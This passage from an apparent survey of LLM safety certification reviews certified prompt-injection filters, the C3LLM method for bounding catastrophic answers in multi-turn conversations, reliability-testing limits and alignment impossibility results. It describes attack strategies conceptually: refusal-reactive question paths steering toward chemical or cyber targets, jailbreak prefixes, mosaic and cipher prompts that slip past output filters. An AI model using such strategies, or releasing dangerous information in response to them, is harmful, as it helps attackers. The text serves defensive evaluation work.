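CPS certified a prompt in 8 of the 12 combinations of two judges, two datasets and three targets, and CRISP did so in all 12. Jawad and colleagues also repeated the CRISP experiment on 50 random splits of the BIPIA data. At a 20% target, CRISP found no certifiable prompt in one split, and the prompts it certified in the other 49 all stayed below the target on new data.

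Small datasets make certification hard. The other prompt-injection dataset had only 149 attacks for certification, so a CPS candidate could miss at most five (3.4%) and still meet a 10% target. On BIPIA, with 903 attacks, it could miss about 7%.

The guarantee assumes that future attacks come from the same distribution as the labelled ones and that the judge doesn't change. It also covers only one attempt per attack. Jawad and colleagues ran a test that let an attacker send up to 100 variants of the same attack. Prompts from two ordinary optimisers then missed about 80% of the attacks, while the CRISP prompt with a 10% target missed at most 7%. This is encouraging, but the test used only 30 attacks, so a miss rate of 7% is compatible with a true rate of up to 22%.

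### Harm that the filter doesn't recognise

An attacker doesn't need an adversarial suffix if the filter misses the plain request. Kumar and colleagues point out that their method with Llama 2 is ineffective for the remaining 8% of harmful prompts, and no choice of d changes that.

Commercial and open-source filters can have much larger gaps. If a developer used Google's filter, Model Armor, inside erase-and-check, its result on BIPIA would certify detection of only 6% of the attacks, compared with 85% for PIGuard. The theorem would hold in both cases, and the difference would come entirely from how well each filter detects attacks with nothing added.

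A filter that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero, so a low miss rate alone does not make a filter useful. On the smaller prompt-injection dataset, Prompt Guard missed 7% of attacks but allowed only 14% of harmless prompts. A useful certificate therefore also needs to include the share of harmless text that the filter allows.

Jawad and colleagues' approach has an advantage here because it certifies the filter's miss rate on labelled attacks, rather than taking the filter's verdicts as the truth. A developer could combine it with erase-and-check. If a judge misses at most 10% of the attacks in some distribution, erase-and-check with that judge misses at most 10% of the same attacks after an attacker has added up to d tokens to each. The harmful-answer rate would also be at most 10%, even if the model complied with every attack that got through. But each prompt would need at least d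 + 1 calls to the judge, and the developer would have to measure the false alarms again.

Another approach is to verify the filter in its internal representation space, where each text is a vector. If the last step of a classifier is linear, it flags a text with vector v when w · v + b is above zero. It then flags every vector within distance r of a known harmful prompt's vector c if w · c + b is greater than r times the length of w. This proof is quick and exact, but it is subject to the embedding gap that Casadio and colleagues described, and a reworded version of the same request may lie outside that distance. The method also requires harmful prompts that are already known.

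*C-SafeGen* cites malicious users of open-source models as a reason to want rigorous guarantees, but anyone who has a model's weights can run it without the safety filter or decoder.

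## Certifying the risk of catastrophic answers in conversation

The certificates and filters described so far mostly deal with one prompt at a time. Someone who wants dangerous information from a chatbot can instead spread the request over a conversation, and a model that refuses a question on its own may answer it after a few related ones. C3LLM, which Wang and colleagues presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, certifies whole conversations. (In a version of the paper with another title, *Quantifying Risks in Multi-turn Conversation with Large Language Models* (2025), they call the method QRLLM.)

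### The certified event

Each certificate concerns one harmful target, a specific piece of information that could help someone cause a catastrophe, such as how to make a toxin. A program draws five questions related to the target and puts them to the model in order. As in an ordinary chat, the model sees the earlier questions and its own answers each time. A judge then decides whether each answer reveals the target. If r₁, …, r₅ are the answers, and J(r) is 1 when the judge decides that r reveals the target and 0 otherwise, the certified probability is

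Pr( J(rᵢ) = 1 for at least one i from 1 to 5 )

One revealing answer makes a five-question conversation catastrophic, even if the model refuses the other four questions. The rate of catastrophic conversations can therefore be much higher than the rate of revealing answers. If each answer had an independent 10% chance of revealing the target, 41% of five-question conversations would be catastrophic, and 65% of ten-question ones. A bound for one conversation length doesn't apply to another. When Wang and colleagues varied the length for a single target, the bounds generally rose with length for three of five models. They changed little for the other two, one of which already failed often in short conversations.

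### Four ways to draw the questions

The targets come from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. Wang and colleagues used 28 targets from its chemical and biological category and 40 from its cybercrime category. For each target, they assembled the pool of 100 related but less harmful questions described earlier.

They then turned each pool into a graph. A small language model converts every question into a vector, and the program links two questions if the cosine similarity of their vectors is between 0.4 and 0.8. The lower limit prevents links between unrelated questions, and the upper limit prevents links between near-duplicates. If the target were something harmless, like a soft drink's secret recipe, a question about how the inventor developed the drink might be linked to one about the flavourings of the period, but not to one about the company's share price.

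Wang and colleagues define four distributions over sequences of five questions:

- Independent questions: the program draws five different questions at random and ignores the links. It puts a randomly assembled jailbreak in front of each question with a probability of 20%, so about a third of these conversations contain no jailbreak.
- Connected paths: the program picks the last question at random and works backwards along the links, choosing at random among the linked questions it hasn't used yet.
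- Paths that end near the target: these work in the same way, except that the last question must itself have a similarity to the target between 0.4 and 0.8.
- Paths that respond to refusals: the program starts anywhere and follows the links forwards. After an answer it favours questions at least as close to the target as the current one, and after a refusal it favours questions further away.

The first distribution represents the least sophisticated attacker and the last represents the most sophisticated. Each specification pairs one target with one distribution, which gives 272 specifications for each model. For each specification, Wang and colleagues sampled 50 conversations, had GPT-4o judge the answers, and computed a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval from the number of catastrophic conversations.

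### Results for six models

They certified six models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large (July 2024), DeepSeek-R1 and Amazon's Nova Premier. The table shows the median lower and upper bounds for the first five.

| Targets | Model | Independent, with jailbreaks | Connected paths | Paths ending near target | Paths responding to refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
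| Chemical and biological | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1–10.6% | 0.1–10.6% | 0.1–10.6% | 0.1–10.6% |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 2.8–20.5% | 7.2–29.1% | 4.5–24.3% | 10.1–33.7% |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 21.2–48.8% | 11.6–35.9% | 19.5–45.7% | 14.6–40.3% |
| | Mistral Large | 55.4–82.1% | 31.8–60.7% | 43.2–71.8% | 45.2–73.5% |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 55.4–82.1% | 22.1–49.8% | 22.9–50.8% | 21.2–48.8% |
| Cybercrime | Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 12.3–37.1% | 19.5–46.7% | 19.5–46.7% |
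| | gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 22.9–50.8% | 30.9–59.7% | 31.8–60.7% |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4–66.3% | 26.4–54.8% | 43.2–71.8% | 39.3–68.2% |
| | Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2% | 40.3–69.1% | 53.3–80.5% | 56.5–83.0% |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 47.2–75.3% | 54.3–81.3% | 54.3–81.3% |

The models rank in nearly the same order under every distribution. Claude has the lowest bounds in every column for both groups of targets, followed by gpt-oss and then Llama, and only Mistral and DeepSeek change places. The level of risk, however, varies greatly with the distribution. Jailbreaks produce the highest bounds for DeepSeek and Mistral, but on cybercrime they produce the lowest for Claude and gpt-oss. A tester who used only the distribution with jailbreaks would put Claude's median lower bound on cybercrime at 2.8%, while connected questions without a jailbreak give 12.3%.

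Wang and colleagues conclude that restricting the last question to the neighbourhood of the target consistently makes the attack more effective. This raised the bounds for all five models on cybercrime, but on chemical and biological targets it made no difference for Claude and lowered the bounds for gpt-oss. They also argue that attackers can gain substantially by reacting to refusals. On cybercrime, the gain is large compared with connected paths that can end anywhere, but paths that simply end near the target do almost as well or better for every model.

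An appendix adds HarmBench's category of other illegal activities, with 30 targets for Claude, gpt-oss and Llama but only the first ten for Mistral and DeepSeek. Claude's highest median interval is 0.5–13.7%, which corresponds to two catastrophic conversations out of 50. Wang and colleagues write that Claude "may be acceptable" for this category in their setting. That seems generous, since the interval doesn't rule out a failure rate of one in eight conversations.

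According to Wang and colleagues, Nova Premier had consistently low risk, largely because its built-in guardrails often block potentially unsafe content. Its certificates therefore apply to the model and its filter together. Someone who downloads Llama or gpt-oss gets no such filter unless they add one, so the comparison with Nova is partly between different kinds of product. Three of the six researchers work for Amazon, which makes Nova, so outsiders have reason to check the Nova result.

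Newer models have since replaced those in the study, and the certificates don't apply to them. The code is public, so anyone can run the certification on a current model. Running all 272 specifications requires generating and judging 68,000 answers across 13,600 conversations. A new run should also record the decoding setting. Wang and colleagues list settings such as the number of samples, the similarity limits and the length of the conversation, but not the temperature at which the models answered.

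### Medians of intervals

The table's bounds on DeepSeek-R1's failure rate in cybercrime conversations, 72.1% and 93.5%, are each the median of 40 numbers. Together they are not a 95% confidence interval for that rate, and no count out of 50 produces them. With 42 catastrophic conversations, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 70.9% to 92.8%, and with 43 it runs from 73.3% to 94.2%. The published figures lie halfway between the two because the median of 40 numbers is the average of the middle two.

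The median summarizes 40 intervals, each of which bounds the rate for one target with 95% confidence, but the median itself has no such guarantee. It describes the result for a typical target and could stay the same even if DeepSeek never failed on some of the others.

The headline finding largely holds for typical targets, but a valid statement about them requires a lower figure. About half of the 40 cybercrime targets must have had at least 43 catastrophic conversations out of 50. With one-sided bounds and a Bonferroni correction for all 40 targets, that count gives a lower bound of about 65%. So with 95% confidence, DeepSeek's true rate is at least about 65% on about half of the targets when the questions are independent and some have jailbreaks.

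Pooling the results would instead estimate how often the model fails on average over the 40 targets. Each model and distribution has 2,000 conversations on cybercrime, and a Clopper-Pearson interval from 2,000 trials is at most about 4.5 percentage points wide. Drawing the same number of conversations for each target makes this interval slightly too wide, if anything. DeepSeek's median interval is 21 points wide because it is only as precise as one of the 40 experiments. With pooled intervals, Wang and colleagues could have separated models whose median intervals overlap, such as gpt-oss and Llama.

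Neither a median nor an average reveals the worst target, which may matter most to a developer. In an extra experiment on one target, Wang and colleagues combined reactions to refusals with jailbreaks. Claude's interval was 21.2–48.8%, with a lower bound higher than any of its medians in the table. Gpt-oss, which has higher bounds than Claude throughout the table, had an interval of 14.6–40.3%. But the counts were 17 out of 50 for Claude and 13 out of 50 for gpt-oss, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

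### How much the judge's errors could explain

Wang and colleagues justify using GPT-4o as the judge by citing earlier studies that used language models this way, but they give no error rates for it on these conversations. Errors matter more here than in a test of single answers because the judge has five chances to raise a false alarm in each conversation. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers, and its errors were independent, it would count 4.9% of harmless conversations as catastrophic.

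That is enough to cast doubt on Claude's results for chemical and biological targets. The median is one catastrophic conversation in 50, and a judge that wrongly flagged only one harmless answer in 250 would produce that rate by itself. Claude's true rate could therefore be below the median lower bound of 0.1%, or even zero. It could also be higher, since the judge may have missed answers that reveal a target indirectly.

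False alarms can't explain the results for DeepSeek on cybercrime. The judge would have to flag about 32% of harmless answers to make a perfectly safe model appear to have 42 or 43 catastrophic conversations out of 50. Its false alarm rate might be closer to that than expected if it tends to misclassify general information about a topic as the target itself, since all the questions are about related topics. But then it should also have flagged many of Claude's answers to the same kinds of question. A sample of answers labelled by people would have to include all the models, because a judge may be more likely to flag one model's style of answer than another's.

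### Questions written by the models under test

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large wrote the questions. For each target, each model came up with ten people and books to ask about and wrote a set of five questions on each. After removing duplicates, the researchers kept 20 of the 30 sets at random, so on average about two-thirds of the questions came from DeepSeek and Mistral, which are also the two models with the highest certified risk.

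This could have raised their bounds. A model might be more likely to answer questions in its own phrasing, or better at working out where they lead. The link between authorship and higher bounds could also be a coincidence, or it could arise because models with weak safety training are the ones that will write such questions. The results can't distinguish these explanations, since every model received the same mixture of questions. But authorship is unlikely to account for the whole difference. DeepSeek's median lower bound on chemical and biological targets rises from 22.1% for connected paths to 55.4% for independent questions with jailbreaks, although both distributions use the same pool. Its weakness to jailbreaks must explain much of that increase.

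Repeating the certification with only the questions that Gemini wrote would directly test whether DeepSeek's and Mistral's own questions had inflated their rates. If their rates fell by much more than the other models' rates, the questions had inflated them. The pools would be only about a third as large, but the intervals would still be valid.

### When refusals change the questions

In three of the four distributions, every model gets the same distribution of questions. In the fourth, the model's refusals affect which question comes next. Frequent refusals lead to more questions far from the target, while the questions keep moving towards it if the model never refuses. Results for the two kinds of model therefore come from different sets of conversations, and the cautious model gets an easier test.

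The intervals are still valid, because the 50 results for a model are independent and all have the same probability of being catastrophic. In the formal definition, a refusal depends only on the current question, while a real chatbot's refusal also depends on the earlier conversation, but this doesn't affect the intervals either. The certificate bounds the success rate of a fixed strategy against a particular model. Attackers do change their approach after a refusal, so for someone worried about them, this is arguably a better comparison than giving every model identical questions.

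The difference between the models' conversations may also be small. Gpt-oss refused roughly 20% of the questions in the researchers' samples, and Claude roughly 15%. A conversation of five questions has four steps between them, so at those rates the program would react to a refusal 0.8 times per conversation on average with gpt-oss and 0.6 times with Claude. When Wang and colleagues varied how strongly the program favours one direction over the other, the bounds for their test target changed only moderately. Claude, gpt-oss and Llama also rank in the same order on the two kinds of path that ignore refusals.

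A developer comparing two versions of one model should be more careful. Suppose an update's only effect is to make the model refuse more of the early questions. Its certified risk under this distribution could fall simply because the program now steers away from the target more often. An attacker who ignored the refusals and kept asking might do as well as before. The developer would also need to certify both versions on one of the fixed distributions.

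### From a 40% bound to 40% of conversations

All possible sequences must be equally likely for a lower bound of 40% to mean that at least 40% of them can trigger a catastrophic answer. The independent questions meet this condition, apart from the jailbreaks.

The paths aren't equally likely. Suppose the program always has two linked questions to choose from on one path and 20 on another. It chooses the last question first, with the same probability in both cases, and then makes four more choices. Each of those has a probability of 1/2 on the first path and 1/20 on the second, so the first path is 10,000 times as likely. If models fail mostly on paths through sparsely connected parts of the graph, the failing paths could make up 40% of the probability but only a tiny fraction of all the paths. When the program responds to refusals, the probabilities also depend on the model, so there is no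 single list of sequences with fixed weights from which to calculate a share.

The interpretation also depends on the word "can". A 40% rate is an average over sequences, so it might mean that 40% of them always lead to a catastrophic answer and the rest never do, or that every sequence leads to one 40% of the time. In the second case, every sequence "can" lead to a catastrophic answer, but none does so reliably. Unless the model always gives the same answer to a given sequence, the bound doesn't measure the share of sequences that fail.

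The remedy depends on whether a minority of sequences always fail or all of them fail occasionally. In the first case, the developer can look for what the failing sequences have in common and train the model on it. In the second, an attacker can repeat any sequence until it fails.

The observed rate of catastrophic answers for Claude's median chemical or biological target is 2%. If every sequence had that same chance of producing one, 50 attempts would have a 64% chance of producing at least one. If instead 2% of the sequences always produced a catastrophic answer and the rest never did, repeating one of the rest would never produce one.

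There is some evidence that the risk in well-trained models is closer to the second case, where failures are occasional and spread out. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) compares the greedy-decoding answer to a prompt with repeated samples for the same prompt. For the stronger, more safety-tuned models, most of the risk came from prompts where the greedy answer was safe but some samples were not. Weaker models had more prompts where even the greedy answer was harmful. The paper tested single prompts, not conversations, so the pattern may differ for C3LLM.

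A small change to Wang and colleagues' design could answer the question. For the three distributions that don't react to refusals, the program could run each sampled sequence of questions twice and count how often both conversations are catastrophic. With a 40% failure rate, both would be catastrophic 40% of the time if the same 40% of sequences always fail and the rest never do, but 16% of the time if every sequence has a 40% chance of failing. The first run of each pair would still give the ordinary certificate, so the extra information would require one more conversation per sample.

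## Why a bound on sampled conversations does not bound catastrophe

C3LLM bounds how often a model reveals a dangerous target in conversations that a program draws at random. Whether a catastrophe follows also depends on how many conversations the model has, what an attacker chooses to ask, what someone can piece together from several conversations, and whether the answers are useful.

### Rare failures in a billion conversations

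To certify with 95% confidence that fewer than one conversation in a million is catastrophic, a tester needs about three million conversations without a failure. A service that then holds a billion conversations could still have a thousand catastrophic ones. Since n conversations without a failure give a bound of about 3/n, to certify less than one expected failure over a model's lifetime, a developer has to run about three times as many test conversations as the model will have with users.

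Engineers faced the same problem when software began to control aircraft. Civil airliners had to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out what failure-free testing could prove about such a target. Suppose an observer has no prior opinion about a program's failure rate and watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. The probability that it will run for another t hours without one is then

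R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The program has an even chance of running without failure for as long as it already has, so it would have to pass a billion-hour test to have an even chance of another billion hours without failure. The same formula applies to conversations. After three million clean conversations, the chance that the next billion will all be clean is 3/1,003, or about 0.3%.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. They calculated that testers running one copy of the system would wait over a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

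Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't solve the problem, because the most frequent faults appear first and each later fix improves the program less. Between the 40th and 130th failures of one system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. Developers who retrain a model against each new jailbreak may see a similar pattern, and retraining can also introduce new failures.

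A good record with earlier products helps only a little. An observer who starts with no opinion and has seen n products meet their target should assign a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) to the next one meeting its target. After ten safe models, the eleventh would still have a one-in-twelve chance of missing the target, even assuming it resembles the others.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive an input but are quick to test. In their example, the expected wait falls to 16 days if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second. Chatbots receive inputs constantly, but developers can run thousands of copies in parallel without waiting for people to type. Three million conversations of five questions require 15 million answers, which is expensive but possible. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011)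 accept that cheaper computing has made much longer tests feasible, and deny that they ever proposed a fixed numerical limit.

They add that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the program that judges the results is accurate. If this program wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, the 15 million answers would produce about 1,500 false alarms. People could review those, but not the millions of answers that the program passed. If the program misses every harmful answer of a certain kind, sampling more conversations won't reveal the mistake.

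Littlewood and Strigini quote the aviation standard of the time, which set no numerical requirement for software errors because no available method gave results that deserved enough confidence. The standard prescribed good practice instead, which they considered insufficient. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for safety-critical software but notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

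### Attackers who try again

An attacker needs only one success. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of producing a catastrophic answer, the chance of at least one in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The attempts are independent if the attacker draws a new conversation from the certified distribution each time, and the chance is then the same whether a few conversations always fail or all of them fail occasionally.

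A developer can certify against repeated attempts by using the same formula in reverse. To limit an attacker with 100 attempts to a 1% chance of success, the failure rate per attempt must be below about 1 in 10,000. Certifying that rate takes about 30,000 conversations without a failure, which is feasible.

Limiting the number of attempts also helps. If the model fails on 1% of attempts, an attacker whose account is closed after ten attempts has a 9.6% chance of at least one success. But an attacker with ten accounts gets 100 attempts and a 63% chance, and someone who has downloaded the model faces no limit.

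All these figures apply to an attacker who draws conversations at random. A real attacker can instead search for a prompt that works every time, and such a prompt may barely affect the certified average.

### Is there always a prompt that works?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain assumptions such a prompt always exists. They treat a model's text as a mixture of two sources, a badly behaved one, P₋, and a well-behaved one, P₊:

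P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

The weight α is the probability of the bad source before any prompt, and safety training makes it small. A prompt changes the weights, because each sentence is evidence about which source the text comes from. Suppose an attacker writes sentences that are each about 148 times as likely to come from the bad source. If α is one in a billion, five such sentences raise the odds to about 70 to 1 in favour of the bad source, and the model continues in that source's manner.

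The theorem gives a sufficient length for the prompt. Every sentence has a behaviour score from −1 to +1, and the bad source's average score is at most γ, a negative number, whatever comes before. To bring the whole model's average score below γ + ε, the attacker needs a prompt of

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences, where β measures how strongly each sentence favours the bad source. (A β of 5 corresponds to the factor of 148, which is e⁵.) With an ε of 0.1, the formula gives about five sentences. Making the bad source 10,000 times less likely adds only about two more.

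Common defences lengthen the prompt an attacker needs but don't rule out such a prompt. If the developer samples 100 answers and shows the user the best-behaved one, the attacker needs about one more sentence at the same β. A system prompt that asks for good behaviour lengthens the attacker's prompt in proportion to its own length. In a conversation, the model's refusals are evidence for the good source, so the theorem requires the attacker to write more text than in a single-prompt attack.

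Wolf and colleagues tested the mechanism on Llama 2 13B, a chat model. They couldn't extract a bad source from it, so they trained a copy to be disagreeable and used the copy's sentences as the prompt. They estimated that the original model would become disagreeable after three sentences, and it took roughly that many. An instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence. They found similar behaviour when the trait was opposition to immigration. Changes of manner and opinion like these may be much easier to cause than the disclosure of dangerous knowledge.

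People often summarise the theorem too broadly, as the claim that some prompt can draw out any behaviour with a non-zero probability. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of making its next sentence harmful, whatever it has read, no prompt can raise that chance. The theorem doesn't apply to this model, because the model has no bad source with a fixed weight α. With such a source, it would produce long, largely harmful texts with a probability of about α, however long they were. Without one, their probability shrinks towards zero as they get longer.

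The proof therefore assumes that part of the model behaves badly after every possible prompt and stays statistically distinct from the rest, or at least that the difference shrinks slowly enough with length. Real models adapt to what they read, which makes the assumption more plausible for them than for the imaginary model. But the experiments used a stand-in for the bad part, and Wolf and colleagues leave open whether real models divide this way. Their theorem also covers only a model with fixed weights, so a separate filter could still block its answers. They suggest that limiting prompt length might help, though a limit of five sentences would make most chatbots useless.

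Even if the theorem holds for a given model, it doesn't contradict a low certified failure rate, because it concerns the worst prompt rather than the average. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model should treat as data. When a model represents instructions and data in the same way, alignment training can improve its average behaviour but cannot guarantee the worst case. The paper recommends changing the architecture. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) also proves an impossibility result for a particular class of defensive software around a model, and argues that such results should lead to better designs rather than to giving up on defence.

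Some guarantees do cover prompts that an attacker chooses, but they rely on assumptions about the attack. SmoothLLM is a defence that makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and follows the majority result. Its original proof assumed that an attack always stops working once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) assumes only that the attack rarely works after that many changes. For example, if an attack had an independent 10% chance of working on each of 11 altered copies, it would work on a majority of them only 0.03% of the time.

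That assumption suits gibberish attacks, which a few changed characters can break. It is much less plausible for prompts like Wolf and colleagues', which are ordinary sentences and stay readable with typos. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* also treats manipulation over several turns of a conversation as a separate threat, and cites increases of up to 32 percentage points in attack success.

### Harm in acceptable pieces

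For C3LLM, Wang and colleagues count a conversation as catastrophic only if a single answer reveals the target. A model that gave a fifth of the instructions in each of five answers could pass every check. A judge that read the whole conversation would catch this, but a user can also ask the five questions in separate conversations, from different accounts or to different companies' models. The certified failure rate could then be zero for each model, even though the user gets the complete instructions.

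*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov et al., 2023) uses the term "mosaic prompting" for attacks that compose a forbidden output from permissible ones. In an extreme case, a filter lets a model answer only "yes" or "no". Each answer is harmless, but at five answers per character, 10,000 answers can spell out a 2,000-character text. A filter could detect this only if it also checked the questions.

Better judges would not remove the problem entirely. Glukhov and colleagues distinguish syntactic censorship, which restricts the form of a text, from semantic censorship, which restricts its meaning. They argue that semantic censorship of outputs is impossible because models follow instructions, including instructions to disguise what they write. For example, a user might describe a cipher and ask the model to answer in it, so that an output filter receives only scrambled letters.

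Checking whether an output will produce forbidden text can also be undecidable. For example, a model could answer with a program that prints the text after a long calculation. Turing showed that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will finish. This result rules out a perfect checker for what a program will print, just as it rules out a perfect checker for insecure code.

A filter can avoid some of these errors by rejecting everything it can't interpret, as program verifiers reject programs they can't prove correct. A bank's customer-service chatbot would lose little by refusing to write ciphers or programs, but a coding assistant would lose most of its value.

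Dividing a task also makes it harder for the attacker, who has to know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together. Errors also accumulate across the pieces. If each of ten pieces has an independent 90% chance of being correct, there is only a 35% chance that all ten are, and a novice may not be able to tell which piece is wrong. Someone who can correct the pieces may already know enough to need little help from the model.

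Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat censorship as a computer security problem and adapt that field's methods. For a chatbot, this could mean monitoring an account's requests over several months or checking who gets access to sensitive subjects. A tester could also certify whole campaigns by sampling plans that spread questions over several conversations and giving the judge all the answers together. The resulting interval would be valid only for the ways of dividing the questions that the tester had thought of.

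### From a harmful verdict to actual harm

A judge decides whether a text looks like dangerous information. C3LLM does not measure whether the text is correct, whether it adds to what the reader could easily find elsewhere, or whether the reader has the skills and equipment to use it. The text can contribute to a catastrophe only if all three are true.

Littlewood and Strigini describe the corresponding step for an industrial plant. An engineer who wants to know how a computer affects the plant's safety needs the probability of each kind of computer failure and the probability that such a failure causes an accident. A certificate for a chatbot bounds the first probability but gives no information about the second.

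Leaving out that second step can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a judge flags 10% of one model's conversations, and one in 1,000 of the flagged conversations would really help someone cause harm. The judge flags 1% of a more capable model's conversations, and one in 20 of those would help. The more capable model looks ten times safer by flag rate, but it gives real help in one conversation in 2,000, compared with one in 10,000 for the other model.

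In Wang and colleagues' examples, Claude and DeepSeek tended to give only general information about chemicals when asked about a toxin without any earlier conversation. After related questions, they gave answers about the specific toxin, and the researchers classified these later answers as catastrophic. This difference is meaningful, but it doesn't establish that a reader could follow the instructions successfully.

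The gap between the judge's verdicts and actual harm weakens lower bounds more than upper bounds. If the judge flags every answer that would help an attacker, an upper bound on the rate of flagged answers is also an upper bound on the rate of helpful ones. But a lower bound on the rate of flagged answers implies no lower bound on the rate of helpful ones, because the flagged answers might all be wrong or contain only information already available in a library.

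The condition that the judge catches every helpful answer is hard to meet. A person who already has a plan may need help only with a step that keeps going wrong. An answer that fixes that step might help them more than a complete set of instructions, but it doesn't reveal the target, so a judge that looks for the target would pass it.

Researchers can measure assistance directly by giving one group of people access to a model and another group only the internet, then comparing how many succeed at a safe task that needs skills similar to those for the harmful one. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the success rate from 10% to 15%, at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs nearly 700 people in each group. Having a language model judge 50 conversations is far cheaper, which helps explain why certificates use such verdicts. Even a good trial would measure only how much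 the model helps its participants, who might be less skilled or less persistent than a real attacker.

### Where certificates still help

A high lower bound on a model's failure rate is strong evidence of danger. If the certified lower bound for some target is above 70%, an attacker who draws only three conversations from the same distribution has a more than 97% chance of getting at least one answer judged catastrophic. An attacker who chooses prompts carefully may do better. The main doubt is whether the flagged answers would work, and experts can settle much of that by reading a sample.

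Certificates can also rank models on a common distribution. A judge that overestimates harm to about the same extent for every model will distort the rates much more than the order. But the ranking may not hold against attackers who search for the best prompts for each model separately, or when the models' harmful answers differ greatly in usefulness.

A low upper bound can support one step of a wider safety argument. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for British nuclear power, under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needed more safety than that, it had to come from separate protection. A chatbot's developer could likewise certify a rate of 1 in 10,000 and add a filter. If the filter misses at most one in 100 of the model's catastrophic answers, users receive such an answer in at most one conversation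 in a million. (If each bound has 95% confidence, both hold together with at least 90% confidence.)

Multiplying the model's failure rate by the filter's miss rate is valid only if that miss rate applies to this model's catastrophic answers. With a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a test of 30,000 conversations would yield about three such answers, too few to measure the miss rate. The developer would have to measure it on other examples, which may be easier to recognise. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar problem with backup programs written by separate teams. The programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so together they are less reliable than the product of their failure rates suggests.

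The argument also depends on assumptions that no sample of conversations can test, such as how attackers will behave. Littlewood and Strigini describe a cautious way to include these assumptions by estimating the probability that each one holds and counting every case in which it doesn't as a failure. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that attackers will keep to the certified distribution. With a certified failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the probability of failure is at most 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1, or just over 10%. Improving the certified rate to one in a million would still leave this bound just over 10%. The developer would therefore gain far more from studying how attackers behave than from sampling more conversations.

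## Certificates, benchmarks and red teaming compared

Red teams study how attackers behave, which a tester who samples from a fixed distribution can't do. Suppose a red team finds that a bank's chatbot reveals customers' account details to someone who claims to be an auditor. This proves that the failure exists, but the trick might work every time or once in a thousand tries. If three of the 500 prompts in a benchmark extract account details, the failure rate on those prompts is 0.6%. If a tester instead draws 500 prompts at random from a published distribution and three succeed, the failure rate over the whole distribution is between 0.1% and 1.7%, with 95% confidence.

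| | Red teaming | Benchmark | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | People or programs that search for failures | A fixed set of prompts and a checker | A specification, with random samples or token probabilities |
| What comes out | Prompts that make the model fail | The failure rate on the chosen prompts | Bounds on the failure rate over a distribution, or for one prompt |
| What would refute it | Nobody can reproduce the failure, or experts judge it harmless | A rerun gives a different score, or the checker proves unreliable | A new sample or calculation puts the rate outside the bounds |
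| Main cost | Skilled people's time, or computing for an automated search | Writing and labelling the prompts | Samples or forward passes, which multiply as the bound gets lower |

Suppose the bank certifies a failure rate below 1%. Another tester then draws 1,000 new prompts from the same distribution and finds 30 failures. The new interval for the failure rate runs from 2.0% to 4.3%, which is strong evidence against the certificate. A single rare jailbreak would not refute the certificate. A red team that finds nothing makes no claim about a rate, so a later jailbreak may show that the team missed something, but it doesn't contradict the team's result.

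### Error bars on benchmarks

Developers can put a confidence interval around a benchmark score too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the standard formula based on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. For a failure rate s measured on n prompts, the 95% interval is

s ± 1.96 × √( s(1 − s) / n )

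The normal-approximation interval works well for large benchmarks with moderate scores, but poorly for safety tests, which often have few prompts and very few failures. With three failures in 500, it runs from slightly below zero to 1.3%, while the Clopper-Pearson interval goes up to 1.7%. With no failures, the formula gives a zero-width interval at 0%, which would mean that the model never fails.

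Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested the formula on 80,000 simulated benchmark results with known true rates. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and even less often on smaller benchmarks. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the approximate Wilson interval (1927). They consider the Clopper-Pearson interval valid but wider than necessary.

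That advice suits an ordinary benchmark, but a certificate has to hold for every possible true rate. Bowyer and colleagues averaged over true rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%, whereas most safety tests involve rates near zero. With one failure in 50 samples, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.35% to 10.5%. A model with a true failure rate of 0.3% fails at least once in 50 answers 14% of the time, and the interval then lies entirely above the true rate. A Clopper-Pearson interval lies entirely above the true rate at most 2.5% of the time. The difference matters to anyone who publishes a lower bound to prove that a model is unsafe.

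Related questions in a benchmark cause the same problem as prompts that share a seed. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Bowyer and colleagues found that even with this correction, confidence intervals are too narrow for small benchmarks.

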